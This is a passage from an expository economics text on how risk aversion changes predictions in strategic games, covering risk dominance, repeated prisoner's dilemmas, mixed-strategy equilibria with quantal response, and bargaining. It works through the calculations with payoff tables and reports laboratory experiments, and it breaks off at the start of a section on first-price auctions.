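The set of rationalisable strategies stops growing once players are risk averse enough. In a finite game without ties, any action dominated by a mixture is then also dominated by a single action, so the predictions depend only on how players rank the outcomes. Gafarov and Salcedo give a sufficient condition for a player to reach this point. For each outcome, they take the ratio of the utility the player would lose by moving to the next-worse outcome to the utility the player would gain by moving to the best one. The condition holds if this ratio is always at least K − 1, where K is the smaller of the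 number of actions and the number of possible situations.

In the betting game K is 2, so the ratio for abstaining has to be at least 1. It is 0.6/1.4 = 0.43 for a risk-neutral player and 0.775/0.640 = 1.21 with square-root utility. A game with ten actions and ten situations would require a ratio of 9, and therefore much stronger risk aversion. The limit is therefore a poor guide to how ordinary people will play large games.

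At the other extreme, players are so risk seeking that they prefer even a small chance of the best outcome to getting the second best for certain. An action then survives only if it is the best response to some definite choice by the opponents. Abstaining does not survive, because someone who knows which team will win should back it.

Weinstein proved that in almost all two-player games, every Nash equilibrium is close to one in which nobody randomises when players are very strongly risk-averse or risk-seeking. In the limit, the players' rankings of the outcomes alone determine which equilibria remain.

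### Choosing between two equilibria

Two hunters can each go after a stag, which takes both of them to catch, or settle for a hare, which either can catch alone.

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | $4 | $0 |
| **Hunt hare** | $1.50 | $1.50 |

Suppose each hunter gets 4 if both hunt stag, 0 for hunting stag alone, and 1.5 for hunting hare. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are pure-strategy equilibria, so they survive any increasing u, and both hunters prefer the first. But a hunter who isn't sure what the other will do hunts stag only if the probability p that the other hunts stag is high enough, and that threshold depends on u. A risk-neutral hunter hunts stag when 4p > 1.5, or when p is above 37.5%. With square-root utility, the condition is 2p > 1.225, or p above about 61%.

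John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed risk dominance as a way to choose between equilibria in such games. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one in which both players choose the action that does better against an opponent equally likely to choose either. The stag equilibrium is risk-dominant when the payoff is money, because the 37.5% threshold is below one half, but square-root utility makes the hare equilibrium risk-dominant instead.

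The prediction reverses at r ≈ 0.29. A value of 0.3 fits Holt and Laury's low-stakes choices, so ordinary risk aversion is enough to cause the reversal.

A more curved utility function favours hare for a reason that extends beyond these particular payoffs. *Playing it Safe* (2023) gives a condition under which every concave transformation makes an action the better of two for a wider range of beliefs. An action meets the condition if it pays less than the other when each is the right choice, but more when each is the wrong one. Hare does, because it pays $1.50 against stag's $4 when right and $1.50 against stag's $0 when wrong.

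Risk dominance doesn't always depend on curvature, though. Suppose two people earn $4 each if they both choose X, $1 each if they both choose Y and nothing if they choose differently. Against an opponent equally likely to choose either, X offers an even chance of $4 or nothing, and Y offers an even chance of $1 or nothing. A player with any increasing utility function prefers X. In the stag hunt, the player compares a gamble with a sure sum, so knowing how they rank the amounts of money isn't enough to determine which they prefer.

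### Cooperation in a repeated game

Ann and Ben might cooperate if they play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Suppose each follows a strategy of permanent punishment, cooperating until someone defects and defecting forever after. The discount factor δ is the weight players give the next round's utility relative to this round's. In experiments, it usually stands for the probability of another round.

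A player who defects earns $5 instead of $3 this round and $1 instead of $3 in every later round. Because the later rounds have a total weight of δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ), cooperating is at least as good as long as

u(5) − u(3) ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × [u(3) − u(1)],

which rearranges to

δ ≥ [u(5) − u(3)] / [u(5) − u(1)].

For risk-neutral players, the lowest δ at which permanent punishment can sustain cooperation is 2/4 = 0.50. With square-root utility, this threshold is (2.236 − 1.732)/(2.236 − 1) = 0.41. Square-root utility flattens as the amount grows, so it shrinks the gain from $3 to $5 more than the loss from $3 to $1. The threshold is 0.32 at r = 1 and 0.17 at r = 2. If δ is 0.45, an analyst who equates utility with money will conclude that permanent punishment can't sustain cooperation, although players with square-root utility could cooperate.

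This calculation assumes that players spend their earnings each period, so that u applies to each round's payment separately. In a laboratory, players normally receive one total at the end. If the game has a random end and u applies to the total, cooperating with someone who also cooperates pays $3, $6 or $9 over one, two or three rounds, while defecting from the start pays $5, $6 or $7. Cooperation now looks riskier, because it earns less if the game ends after one round. With square-root utility of the total, the threshold rises from 0.50 to about 0.57, whereas it falls to 0.41 when u applies to each round separately.

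*Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026) also finds that risk aversion raises the threshold. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a computer that they knew would punish defection permanently. The risk-neutral threshold was 0.50. The researchers calculated that, at a continuation probability of 0.67, defection would be the best choice only if r were above 1.1, so they did not expect risk attitudes to matter in their games.

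Only 1–3% of participants in each of the three samples followed the risk-neutral optimum perfectly. In each sample, between 40% and 54% cooperated at least once after they had defected, when the computer was certain to defect for the rest of the game. They took a payoff of 15 when they could have had 30. No increasing utility function can explain that choice, whether players spend their earnings or save them.

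Even when players spend their earnings each round, a lower threshold does not guarantee more cooperation, because Ann also has to worry that Ben might defect from the start and leave her with nothing in the first round. If each player considers only permanent punishment and always defecting, permanent punishment is risk dominant when δ is at least 0.60 for risk-neutral players and 0.67 for players with square-root utility. Square-root utility therefore makes cooperation harder to justify with a stranger, even though it makes cooperation easier to sustain between players who trust each other.

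That could be one reason experiments don't clearly support the simple prediction. *The effect of nonlinear utility on behaviour in repeated prisoner's dilemmas* (2010) measured participants' utility and then had them play several repeated games. It found that risk aversion promoted cooperation, but found no evidence that concave utility did.

Subtracting $6 from every payoff, which makes every outcome a loss, can also move the threshold. With a value curve that mirrors the square root for losses, the threshold rises from 0.41 to 0.59 because the player is now risk seeking. Raub and Snijders (1997), in *Gains, Losses, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas and Collective Action*, derive this kind of difference for S-shaped utility. They also show that it reverses if people are risk averse for both gains and losses and become less risk averse as they get richer. In their experiment, only a minority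 of participants behaved as S-shaped utility predicts. Cooperation rates generally did not differ between gains and losses, but they varied with people's attitudes to risk.

### When a larger sum is worse

If utility does not always rise with money, even predictions that need only a ranking of outcomes can fail. Suppose Ann and Ben play the prisoner's dilemma once, and both find a $1 payment so insulting that they would rather have nothing. They still prefer $5 to $3 and $3 to nothing.

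Defecting is still the best response to a player who cooperates. But against a player who defects, Ann now prefers to cooperate and get nothing, so defecting no longer dominates and mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. The game has two pure-strategy equilibria, in each of which one player defects and the other cooperates. An analyst who looked only at the money would predict that both players defect, even though each would then prefer to switch to cooperating.

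In the repeated game, the threat of permanent punishment is no longer credible, even though the $1 outcome has become a harsher punishment. The threat relied on both players being willing to defect forever, and each would now do better by cooperating while the other defects.

If the analyst describes the $1 outcome as a payment plus an insult, as with the one-cent tip, the pure-strategy predictions hold again for any utility function that matches the corrected ranking.

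## Risk aversion in games with mixed strategies

In a mixed-strategy equilibrium of a two-by-two game, a player is willing to randomise because the opponent's probabilities make both actions equally good. The probabilities that do this depend on the player's own utility function. When one player becomes more risk averse, the theory therefore predicts that the opponent's probabilities will change and the player's own will not.

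### Whose probabilities change

In 1995 the economist Jack Ochs ran an experiment with a version of Ann and Ben's coin-matching game in which one of Ann's prizes, X, can be larger than the rest. The first number in each cell is Ann's prize.

| | Ben plays Left | Ben plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays Up** | X, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Ann plays Down** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

As in the original game, the only equilibrium is mixed. Suppose Ben plays Right with probability q, and set u(0) = 0. Up then gives Ann an expected utility of (1 − q) × u(X), and Down gives her q × u(1). These are equal when

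q = u(X) / [u(X) + u(1)].

| X | Ben plays Right if Ann is risk neutral | Ben plays Right if Ann has square-root utility | Ann plays Up in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 67% | 50% |
| 9 | 90% | 75% | 50% |

Suppose X is 9, Ann has square-root utility, and Ben plays Right 90% of the time. Up is worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 to Ann and Down is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so she always plays Down. But then Ben would do better playing Left. Ann is indifferent between Up and Down only when Ben plays Left 25% of the time.

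Ben's payoffs determine how often Ann plays Up. He wins 1 with Left if she plays Down, and 1 with Right if she plays Up, so he is indifferent between Left and Right only if she plays each of her actions half the time. Neither X nor Ann's utility function affects this. The curvature of Ben's utility function doesn't either, because he can only get 1 or 0. The theory therefore predicts that raising Ann's prize from 1 to 9 will not make her play Up more often.

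This equilibrium is demanding for Ben. When Ann plays Up half the time, every mix gives him the same payoff, yet he has to choose the one that makes her indifferent between her actions given her utility function. He could learn that function only by watching her play.

### What people did in Ochs's game

Ochs had 16 people play each version of the game for 56 to 64 rounds, pairing them at random and keeping each person in one role. He paid them in lottery tickets, a method meant to make people act as if they were risk neutral. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, compare his results with the theory. People in Ann's role played Up about half the time when X was 1 and more often when X was larger, which economists call an own-payoff effect.

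Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, lists the results for X = 4 by blocks of rounds. Over 52 rounds, people in Ann's role played Up 56% of the time, compared with a predicted 50%. People in Ben's role played Right 65% of the time, which is far from the risk-neutral prediction of 80% but close to the 67% predicted by square-root utility. Curved utility can therefore explain Ben's choices here but not Ann's.

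The own-payoff effect is much stronger when people play only once. *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China* (2023) describes an experiment by Goeree and Holt in which Up could pay $3.20 and the other payoffs were 40 or 80 cents. Of the people in Ann's role, 96% played Up, although the equilibrium was again 50%. Risk aversion would make the $3.20 less tempting, so it cannot explain why so many played Up.

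### Adding noise to the equilibrium

One explanation is that people make mistakes, and that others take those mistakes into account. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) builds this into the definition of equilibrium. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose better actions more often than worse ones, but don't always choose the best one, and they have correct beliefs about how often the opponent makes each choice.

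The most common version uses the logit formula. If Up has an expected payoff of π(Up) and Down one of π(Down), Ann plays Up with probability

P(Up) = exp(π(Up)/μ) / [exp(π(Up)/μ) + exp(π(Down)/μ)],

where μ is the amount of noise. If Up is better by 1 and μ is also 1, she plays Up 73% of the time. At μ = 0.25 she plays it 98% of the time. As μ approaches zero she almost always chooses the better action, and the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium. As μ becomes very large, she approaches a coin toss.

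This produces an own-payoff effect because the player who should be indifferent no longer is. With X = 9 and risk-neutral players, Ben has to play Right 90% of the time to keep Ann indifferent. If noise lowers this to 80%, Up pays her 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 on average and Down pays 0.8, so she plays Up more than half the time. The difference grows with X. At μ = 1, the model predicts that she plays Up 50% of the time when X is 1, 72% when it is 4 and 89% when it is 9.

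However, noise alone tends to make the effect too strong. Turocy refitted the logit model to Ochs's data for X = 4, assuming risk neutrality and converting the points into money.

| Rounds | Up, observed | Up, fitted | Right, observed | Right, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 53% | 62% | 63% | 62% |
| 17–32 | 57% | 61% | 61% | 59% |
| 33–48 | 61% | 61% | 70% | 70% |
| 49–52 | 46% | 50% | 72% | 80% |

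In the first half of the experiment, Ben's side played Right much less than 80% of the time, which the model can explain only with a lot of noise. With that much noise, Ann's side should have played Up more often than they did. The fit is excellent in the third block. The last block has only four rounds, and the best fit there has almost no noise.

Curvature reduces the noise needed to fit the data. Without it, enough noise to put Right at 65% puts Up at 62%, compared with the 56% observed on average over all 52 rounds. Square-root utility lowers Ben's Nash probability from 80% to 67%, so a little noise is enough. Setting μ to 0.21 in the same money units gives 56% for Up and 64% for Right.

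This is weak evidence by itself, because a model with two adjustable parameters can often match two frequencies. Noise raises a similar worry. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in any single game unless we restrict the noise more than researchers usually had. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) responds to an earlier draft of that argument with a version that has testable restrictions. Players must choose better actions more often than worse ones, and they must choose an action more often when its payoff rises. The logit formula meets both conditions.

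### A game with safe and risky actions

Goeree and colleagues designed an experiment in which noise and risk aversion lead to different predictions. In their Game 4, each player has a safe action that pays 200 or 160 cents and a risky one that pays 370 or 10.

| | Left (Ben's safe action) | Right (Ben's risky action) |
|---|---|---|
| **Up (Ann's safe action)** | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| **Down (Ann's risky action)** | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

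If Ann is risk neutral and Ben plays Right with probability q, Up pays her 200 − 40q on average and Down pays 370 − 360q. These are equal at q = 170/320, or 53%. The same calculation for Ben gives a 53% probability that Ann plays Up.

Without risk aversion, noise can't push Right below 50%. If Ben played Right less than half the time, Ann's risky action, Down, would pay more on average than her safe one, so she would play Down more than half the time. But Ben's risky action, Right, pays 370 when Ann plays Down, so it would be better for him than Left. He would then play Right more than half the time, which contradicts the assumption.

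The experimenters recruited 68 people at the University of Virginia, Caltech and Pasadena City College, in six groups of 10 or 12. Each person played ten rounds in one role against randomly chosen opponents. Players in one role chose Up 47% of the time, and players in the other chose Right 35% of the time. Right was below half in all six groups, ranging from 28% to 48%. If each group had been equally likely to fall on either side of 50%, the chance of all six falling below it would be one in 64. Up ranged from 36% to 56%, with groups on both sides of half.

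With square-root utility, Ann is indifferent when Ben plays Right with probability

q = (√370 − √200) / [(√370 − √200) + (√160 − √10)] = 5.09 / (5.09 + 9.49) ≈ 35%.

This matches how people played in Ben's role. But the payoffs are symmetric, so if Ben has square-root utility too, Ann must play Up 35% of the time, and people played it 47% of the time. The prediction for Ann is also strange, because Up is her safe action and its predicted frequency falls from 53% to 35%. This happens because Ben gets only 10 cents if he plays Right when she plays Up. If he dislikes risk, she has to play Up less often before he is willing to play Right.

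| | Up | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 47% | 35% |
| Nash equilibrium, risk neutral | 53% | 53% |
| Nash equilibrium, square-root utility | 35% | 35% |
| Logit equilibrium, risk neutral, any amount of noise | 49–53% | 50–54% |
| Logit equilibrium, r = 0.44 and μ = 0.15 | 47% | 35% |

The last row shows Goeree and colleagues' best fit, with utilities rescaled so that 10 cents is worth 0 and 370 cents is worth 1. When Ben plays Right 35% of the time, a player with r = 0.44 finds Up and Down almost equally good. In a Nash equilibrium, an indifferent player can choose any probability, but a noisy player who is nearly indifferent must choose each action about half the time. Ann therefore plays Up 47% of the time. This makes Right too risky for Ben, so he mostly plays Left.

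### How stable is r?

If r measures people's attitude to risk, one value should fit the data from different games. Goeree and colleagues fitted the model separately to three data sets. The third came from *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber, 2000), which used games like Ochs's.

| Data | Estimate of r | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
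| Ochs's three games | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Game 4 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's four games | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Lottery choices | 0.31 | 0.03 |

Everyone who played Game 4 also completed a lottery menu like Holt and Laury's, with the game's safe and risky payoffs as prizes. They chose the safe lottery 54% of the time. The resulting estimate of r is 0.31, lower than the 0.44 from the game, but the standard errors are large enough that the difference could be due to chance.

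Goeree and colleagues also applied the values of r and μ from the lottery choices directly to Game 4. The prediction was close to how people played, though it predicted Right slightly too often. This is better evidence than the fitted model because the researchers did not adjust anything to match the game.

We can test r in a similar way by putting the 0.44 from Game 4 into the formula for Ben's Nash probability in two of McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's games. Ann's prizes were 90 or 10 in one game and 40 or 10 in the other.

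| Ann's prizes | Right, risk neutral | Right, r = 0.44 | Right, observed | Up, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 or 10 | 90% | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| 40 or 10 | 80% | 68% | 68% | 55% |

The match for Right is remarkable because the value of r comes from a different game. Some of it must be luck, since only two groups played the second game and noise also affects how often people play Right. The formula can't explain why people played Up more than half the time in both games, and more often for the larger prize.

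McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber also tested the logit model's prediction that risk-neutral players choose more accurately when payoffs are larger, because mistakes cost more. When they multiplied Ann's prizes by four, choices by players in her role hardly changed, with Up at 63% before and 59% after. They attributed this to differences between people. Goeree and colleagues show that risk aversion can also explain it. At r = 0.43, four times the money gives only about 2.2 times the utility, so the stakes rise less than the money does. In their model, the remaining effects on the equilibrium roughly cancel out.

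The noise parameter μ was much less stable than r, with estimates of 0.010, 0.150 and 0.042, partly because the experiments used different payoff scales and procedures. Someone who wants to predict play in a new game can use the estimates of r from this work, but it's harder to know which μ to use. In its more complex models, *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024) instead uses neural networks to estimate the noise from each game's payoff table. Its simplest model has one value each for risk aversion, noise and depth of strategic reasoning.

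The estimates of r are also less precise than their agreement suggests. When Turocy simulated 30 small experiments with Game 4, each with 100 rounds of play and a true r of 0.44, the estimates ranged from 0.35 to 0.91. A single value of r also leaves out large differences between people. When Goeree and colleagues allowed r to vary from person to person in Game 4, its mean was 0.55 and its standard deviation about 0.63.

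### Curvature or distorted probabilities?

People might also avoid risky actions because they misjudge probabilities. Goeree and colleagues tested this by keeping utility linear and applying a weighting function to the probability that the opponent plays safe. The function's only parameter, δ, equals 1 when people use the true probabilities. When δ is below 1, they overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, as in prospect theory.

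The probability-weighting model fits Ochs's data almost as well as risk aversion does, but only with δ = 1.32. At that value, people treat a 10% chance as about 5% and a 90% chance as about 95%, the reverse of the pattern Tversky and Kahneman found. This value of δ therefore contradicts the evidence from individual gambles, whereas the estimates of the risk-aversion parameter r roughly agree with that evidence.

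The risk-aversion explanation has a problem too. If Ochs's lottery tickets had made people risk neutral, r should have been close to zero in his data, but it was 0.42. Goeree and colleagues conclude that the tickets didn't work, but r may also capture some other reason for undervaluing a large prize.

An experiment by Friedman and Ward (2020), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, makes the second possibility more plausible. They used a game like Ochs's, with 20 in place of 1, and asked people several times how likely they thought each of the opponent's actions was, so we can compare each choice with the belief behind it. Suppose X is 80. A risk-neutral Ann should play Up if she thinks Left has more than a 20% chance, but with square-root utility she should play Up only if she thinks the chance is more than 33%. Someone who believes the chance is 25% and plays Down is making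 a mistake if she is risk neutral, but not if she has square-root utility.

In every game, Friedman and Ward found a range of beliefs for which people in Ann's role chose the action with the lower expected payoff more than half the time. This is inconsistent with even regular quantal response equilibrium. A concave utility function would explain it, but Friedman and Ward reject risk aversion as an explanation because the payoffs were again chances of winning a prize.

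Beliefs were noisy as well. When the same person reported a belief about the same game five times without learning any results, the answers spanned 23 percentage points on average. People in Ben's role also greatly overestimated how often people in Ann's role would go for a large prize. The logit model assumes that beliefs are correct, so when we fit it to choices alone, errors in beliefs can bias our estimates of μ or r.

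### Newer tests of risk-averse equilibrium

*Comparing theories of one-shot play out of treatment* (Külpmann and Kuzmics, 2022) tests several theories' predictions for new games that people played once. The theories' parameters were set using existing data from other games and other people. Accounting for risk aversion significantly improved the predictions, and Nash equilibrium with risk aversion was among the best theories for four of the six groups of players.

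The two exceptions were players whose own payoffs were lopsided, like Ann's, in variants of matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors. We should expect risk aversion alone to fail to explain these players' behaviour, because the curvature of Ann's utility function changes only Ben's equilibrium probabilities. The exceptions also support Goeree and colleagues' view that explaining her behaviour requires something else, such as noise.

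Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, report that a risk-averse version of quantal response equilibrium can reproduce average play in Game 4 and 12 other games to within 1%. Their model measures risk without expected utility. They mainly wanted an equilibrium that learning algorithms could compute efficiently, but also wanted to show that it included realistic human behaviour. They fitted the parameters to each game's results, so the close match shows that the model is flexible, but not that it can predict play in advance.

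*Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China* reports the results that are hardest to reconcile with the fitted model. In 2012, students at Tsinghua University in Beijing played two of Goeree and Holt's games for 50 rounds each. In both games, Ann earns 8 for Down against Right and 4 if she fails to match. For Up against Left, she earns 32 in the first game and 4.4 in the second.

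| Payoff for Up against Left | Up, equilibrium | Up, observed | Right, risk neutral | Right, square-root utility | Right, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 50% | 53% | 88% | 82% | 73% |
| 4.4 | 50% | 40% | 9% | 11% | 28% |

Players in Ann's role chose Up about half the time in the first game, so the own-payoff effect had almost vanished. But given how often players in Ben's role chose Right, Up paid 11.4 on average and Down only 6.9, so a risk-neutral player who makes occasional mistakes should have chosen Up much more often. An r of about 1.1 would make the two actions equally good, but it predicts that Right is played only 12% of the time in the second game, where people played it 28% of the time. Ordinary curvature barely changes that prediction because 4.4 is close to 4.

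The researchers could fit the results by assuming that players wanted their opponents to earn less, and they suggest that cultural differences may explain why earlier American experiments came out differently. Another possible reason is that the students knew some game theory. All had heard of it, and 32% had taken a course. Those who had taken a course played somewhat closer to equilibrium in Ann's role, although the evidence for this was weak.

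### When risk aversion earns more money

Risk-averse people usually earn less on average because they turn down gambles with higher expected payoffs. In a mixed-strategy equilibrium they can earn more, because their opponents play differently. In Ochs's game with X = 9, a risk-neutral Ann earns 0.90 per round on average. If she has square-root utility, Ben plays Left 25% of the time instead of 10%. She still plays Up half the time, so she earns ½ × 0.25 × 9 + ½ × 0.75 × 1 = 1.50.

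Engelmann and Steiner (2006), in *The Effects of Risk Preferences in Mixed-Strategy Equilibria of 2×2 Games*, work out when a player gains from becoming more risk averse. Suppose Up is the action whose payoff to Ann depends more on what Ben does, and it pays more when he plays Left. If Ann becomes more risk averse, Up becomes less attractive to her, and Ben has to play Left more often to make her indifferent again. She gains if she prefers Ben to play Left whichever action she chooses.

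In Ochs's game, she wants Left only when she has played Up. More of Left then helps her when she plays Up and hurts her when she plays Down. Let G be what she gains from Left instead of Right when she plays Up, and L what she loses when she plays Down. If she plays Down k times for every time she plays Up, her average earnings rise when

G > k × L.

Here G is 9, L is 1 and k is 1, so risk aversion raises Ann's average earnings. Ben's payoffs determine k, so they can reverse this result. Suppose X is 4 and we raise Ben's prize for playing Right against Up from 1 to 9. To keep a risk-neutral Ben indifferent, Ann must now play Up 10% of the time, so k is 9. The condition fails because G is now 4, which is less than kL = 9. Ann's average earnings are 0.80 if she is risk neutral and 0.73 if she has square-root utility.

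Engelmann and Steiner calculate that risk aversion raises a player's expected money in more than three quarters of games with a mixed-strategy equilibrium, if we draw all the payoffs independently from the same distribution. In some of those games, they prove this only for small amounts of risk aversion. The result also requires people to play the mixed equilibrium, which they often don't.

In Game 4, each player prefers the other to play one particular action, whatever they play themselves, so each benefits from their own risk aversion. In the risk-neutral equilibrium, each earns an average of 179 cents per round. If both have square-root utility, Ann earns 224 and Ben 206. At the frequencies people actually played, Ann's side would average about 217 cents and Ben's about 188, both more than in the risk-neutral equilibrium. As Engelmann and Steiner point out, risk aversion has the opposite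 effect in bargaining, where it weakens a player's position by making the possibility of no agreement more threatening.

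## Risk aversion in bargaining and auctions

Suppose Ann and Ben can share $100 if they agree on how to divide it, and get nothing if they don't. The more Ben dislikes the prospect of leaving with nothing, the more he will give up to avoid it. The same dislike makes him bid more in an auction, where a low bid could mean losing.

### Nash's bargaining solution

In 1950 John Nash proposed a rule for predicting what two bargainers will agree on. For each possible agreement, we work out how much utility each player gains compared with no agreement, and multiply the two gains. The prediction is the agreement with the largest product. Nash proved that no other rule satisfies four conditions:

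- No other agreement would make one player better off without hurting the other.
- Players in identical positions get identical results.
- Changing the zero or unit of either player's utility makes no difference.
- Removing agreements that the players would not have chosen makes no difference.

If Ann and Ben are both risk neutral, they split the $100 equally. If Ben instead has square-root utility and gets x dollars, the product of their utilities is (100 − x) × √x. This product is 354 at $50 each and reaches its maximum of 385 when Ben gets $33.33 and Ann gets $66.67.

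Ann gets more because she is more willing to risk a breakdown. Suppose they are about to agree on $50 each. Ann would hold out for $51 if the risk of the talks collapsing were below about 2%, but Ben would do so only if it were below about 1%, so Ann can push harder. At a split of $66.67 for Ann and $33.33 for Ben, both would accept a risk of up to about 1.5% for another dollar.

Risk aversion changes the split only if the players differ in it. If Ann had square-root utility too, they would again split the money equally. The prediction also depends on applying the square root to the winnings alone. If Ben has $1,000 in the bank and applies the square root to his total wealth, he gets $49.70.

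Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved in 1981 that Ann does at least as well whenever a more risk-averse player replaces Ben. The argument for the division of a sum of money has three steps.

1. Nash's product is largest when moving a dollar from one player to the other would change both players' utility gains by the same percentage.
2. Making Ben more risk averse means applying a concave function k to his utility gain, with k(0) = 0. Because k flattens as it rises, its slope at any point is no greater than its average slope up to that point. Another dollar therefore raises his new utility gain by a smaller percentage than before, or at most the same percentage.
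3. Ann's percentages haven't changed, so the two can be equal only if Ben gets the same amount or less.

Their result also holds for a rival rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both players the same fraction of the most utility each could have got. If Ben has square-root utility, he gets $38.20 and Ann gets $61.80. Each receives about 62% of the utility they would get from the whole $100.

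| Ben's r | Ben's share, Nash | Ben's share, Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| 0.3 | $41.18 | $43.85 |
| 0.5 | $33.33 | $38.20 |
| 0.9 | $9.09 | $16.49 |

### Alternating offers

Nash's rule leaves out how people negotiate. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein analysed a game in which a player who rejects an offer can make the next one. Suppose each rejection carries a 10% risk that the talks end with nothing for either side. In equilibrium, whoever makes the offer gives the other player just enough that they would gain nothing by rejecting it.

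Let a be Ann's share when she makes the offer and a′ her share when Ben does. If Ann is risk neutral, she accepts a′ when it is at least 0.9a. Ben accepts 100 − a when √(100 − a) is at least 0.9 × √(100 − a′). Treating both conditions as equalities gives a = 70.11 and a′ = 63.10, so Ben gets $29.89 if Ann makes the first offer and $36.90 if he does. With a 1% risk of breakdown, he gets $33.00 or $33.67, respectively. As the risk shrinks further, both amounts approach the $33.33 that Nash's rule predicts.

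Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, finds it rather surprising that such different models agree about risk aversion. The agreement depends on whether the players worry about breakdown or delay. If they worry about delay, the relevant curve describes how they value money now against money later, which a lottery menu doesn't measure.

Splitting the negotiation into stages can soften the effect. *Divide the Dollar and Conquer More* applies Nash's rule over several rounds. In each round, the players divide part of the money and keep what they have already agreed. If Ann and Ben divide $50 and then another $50, Ben gets $16.67 in the first round. With that money secure, a breakdown in the second round frightens him less, so he gets $22.61, for a total of $39.28. Even with stages, the more risk-averse player never gets more than half.

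Some models reverse the prediction. Osborne's *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model* studies a war of attrition, where each player waits for the other to give in and has incomplete information about them. If one player becomes more risk averse, this can hurt the opponent, and people may even want to seem more risk averse than they are. This resembles the result for mixed strategies, where a risk-averse player needs better odds to stay indifferent.

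### Agreements that are themselves gambles

So far, an agreement has given Ben a guaranteed sum, and the only risk was that he and Ann might not reach one. Many real agreements, such as a partnership in a new business, are themselves risky. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) shows that risk aversion can then be an advantage. If an agreement could leave a player worse off than no agreement, a more risk-averse player gets better terms.

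For example, suppose Ann and Ben divide 100 lottery tickets. Each then has a separate draw for $16, with a chance of winning equal to their percentage of the tickets, and gets $4 if they lose. If they fail to agree, each gets a fixed disagreement payment. Ann is risk neutral and Ben has square-root utility. We can set each player's utility at 0 for $4 and 1 for $16, so an agreement's utility is simply the player's chance of winning. Nash's rule then gives Ben a share of

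½ × (1 + Ben's utility from disagreement − Ann's utility from disagreement).

| Disagreement payment | Ben's share of the tickets |
|---|---|
| $2 | 44% |
| $3 | 47% |
| $4 | 50% |
| $5 | 52% |
| $8 | 54% |

When disagreement pays $2, Ben makes concessions because any agreement protects him from the worst result. When it pays $5, he can walk away with a sure sum that is better than losing the lottery, so he needs more tickets than Ann to make the gamble worthwhile. When it pays $4, the same as losing the lottery, only two sums are possible. Ben's risk aversion then has no effect, because there is no middle amount for him to value differently from a risk-neutral bargainer.

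### Bargaining experiments

Keith Murnighan, Roth and Françoise Schoumaker used this reversal to test the theory in three experiments published in 1988. They first measured people's risk aversion with choices such as one between a sure $5 and a lottery paying $16 or $4. They matched more risk-averse people with less risk-averse ones and had each pair divide lottery tickets in two games. In one game the disagreement payment was higher than the lottery's smaller prize, and in the other it was lower. The theory predicts that the more risk-averse player will get better terms when the disagreement payment is higher than the smaller prize.

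The agreements supported that prediction, but only modestly, according to *Risk Aversion in Bargaining* (Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker, 1985), an earlier version of the work. The effect may have been hard to detect because the theory predicts small differences at these stakes. In the example above, raising the disagreement payment from $3 to $5 increases Ben's share by only about four percentage points.

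Roth compares this with the much larger effect of whether a player knows the other's prize, which the theory says should not matter. In a 1982 experiment, he and Murnighan had pairs divide lottery tickets when one player's prize was $20 and the other's was $5. Losing the lottery paid the same as failing to agree, so risk aversion should have had no effect and each player should have got half the tickets. When the $5 player didn't know the other prize, most agreements were close to an equal split. When the $5 player did know, many pairs gave the $20 player about 20% of the tickets, which makes both players' expected winnings $4.

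That is a difference of 30 percentage points. Roth calls such obvious solutions focal points and thinks they work by affecting which demands people find credible. When players knew each other's prizes only in units of an artificial commodity, the information did not have the same effect, although it should have been just as useful for calculating a strategy.

The $5 players who knew both prizes got better terms when they reached an agreement, but they reached fewer agreements, so they earned no more on average. Negotiations failed most often, a third of the time, when the $5 player knew both prizes, the $20 player did not, and the $5 player couldn't tell whether the $20 player's disbelief was genuine or a bargaining ploy.

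Newer work considers negotiations in which only one side bears a risk, such as when a manager agrees to pay an employee a fixed sum from uncertain profits and keeps the rest. *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant* describes a theoretical result by White (2008), in which the person who bears the risk can benefit from it and may even prefer it if they are risk averse. The uncertainty makes each dollar of future income more valuable to them, so they bargain more patiently. In the paper's experiment, people exposed to risk sometimes gained, but the less risk-averse gained more. Risk also led to more disagreements, apparently because it gave the two sides competing ideas of a fair division. Risk aversion therefore has some influence on bargaining, but its measured effects are small enough that other features of a negotiation can hide them.

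### Bids in a first-price auction

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. A bidder who values the object at v and wins with a bid of b makes a profit of v − b. Raising the bid improves the chance of winning but reduces the profit from winning.

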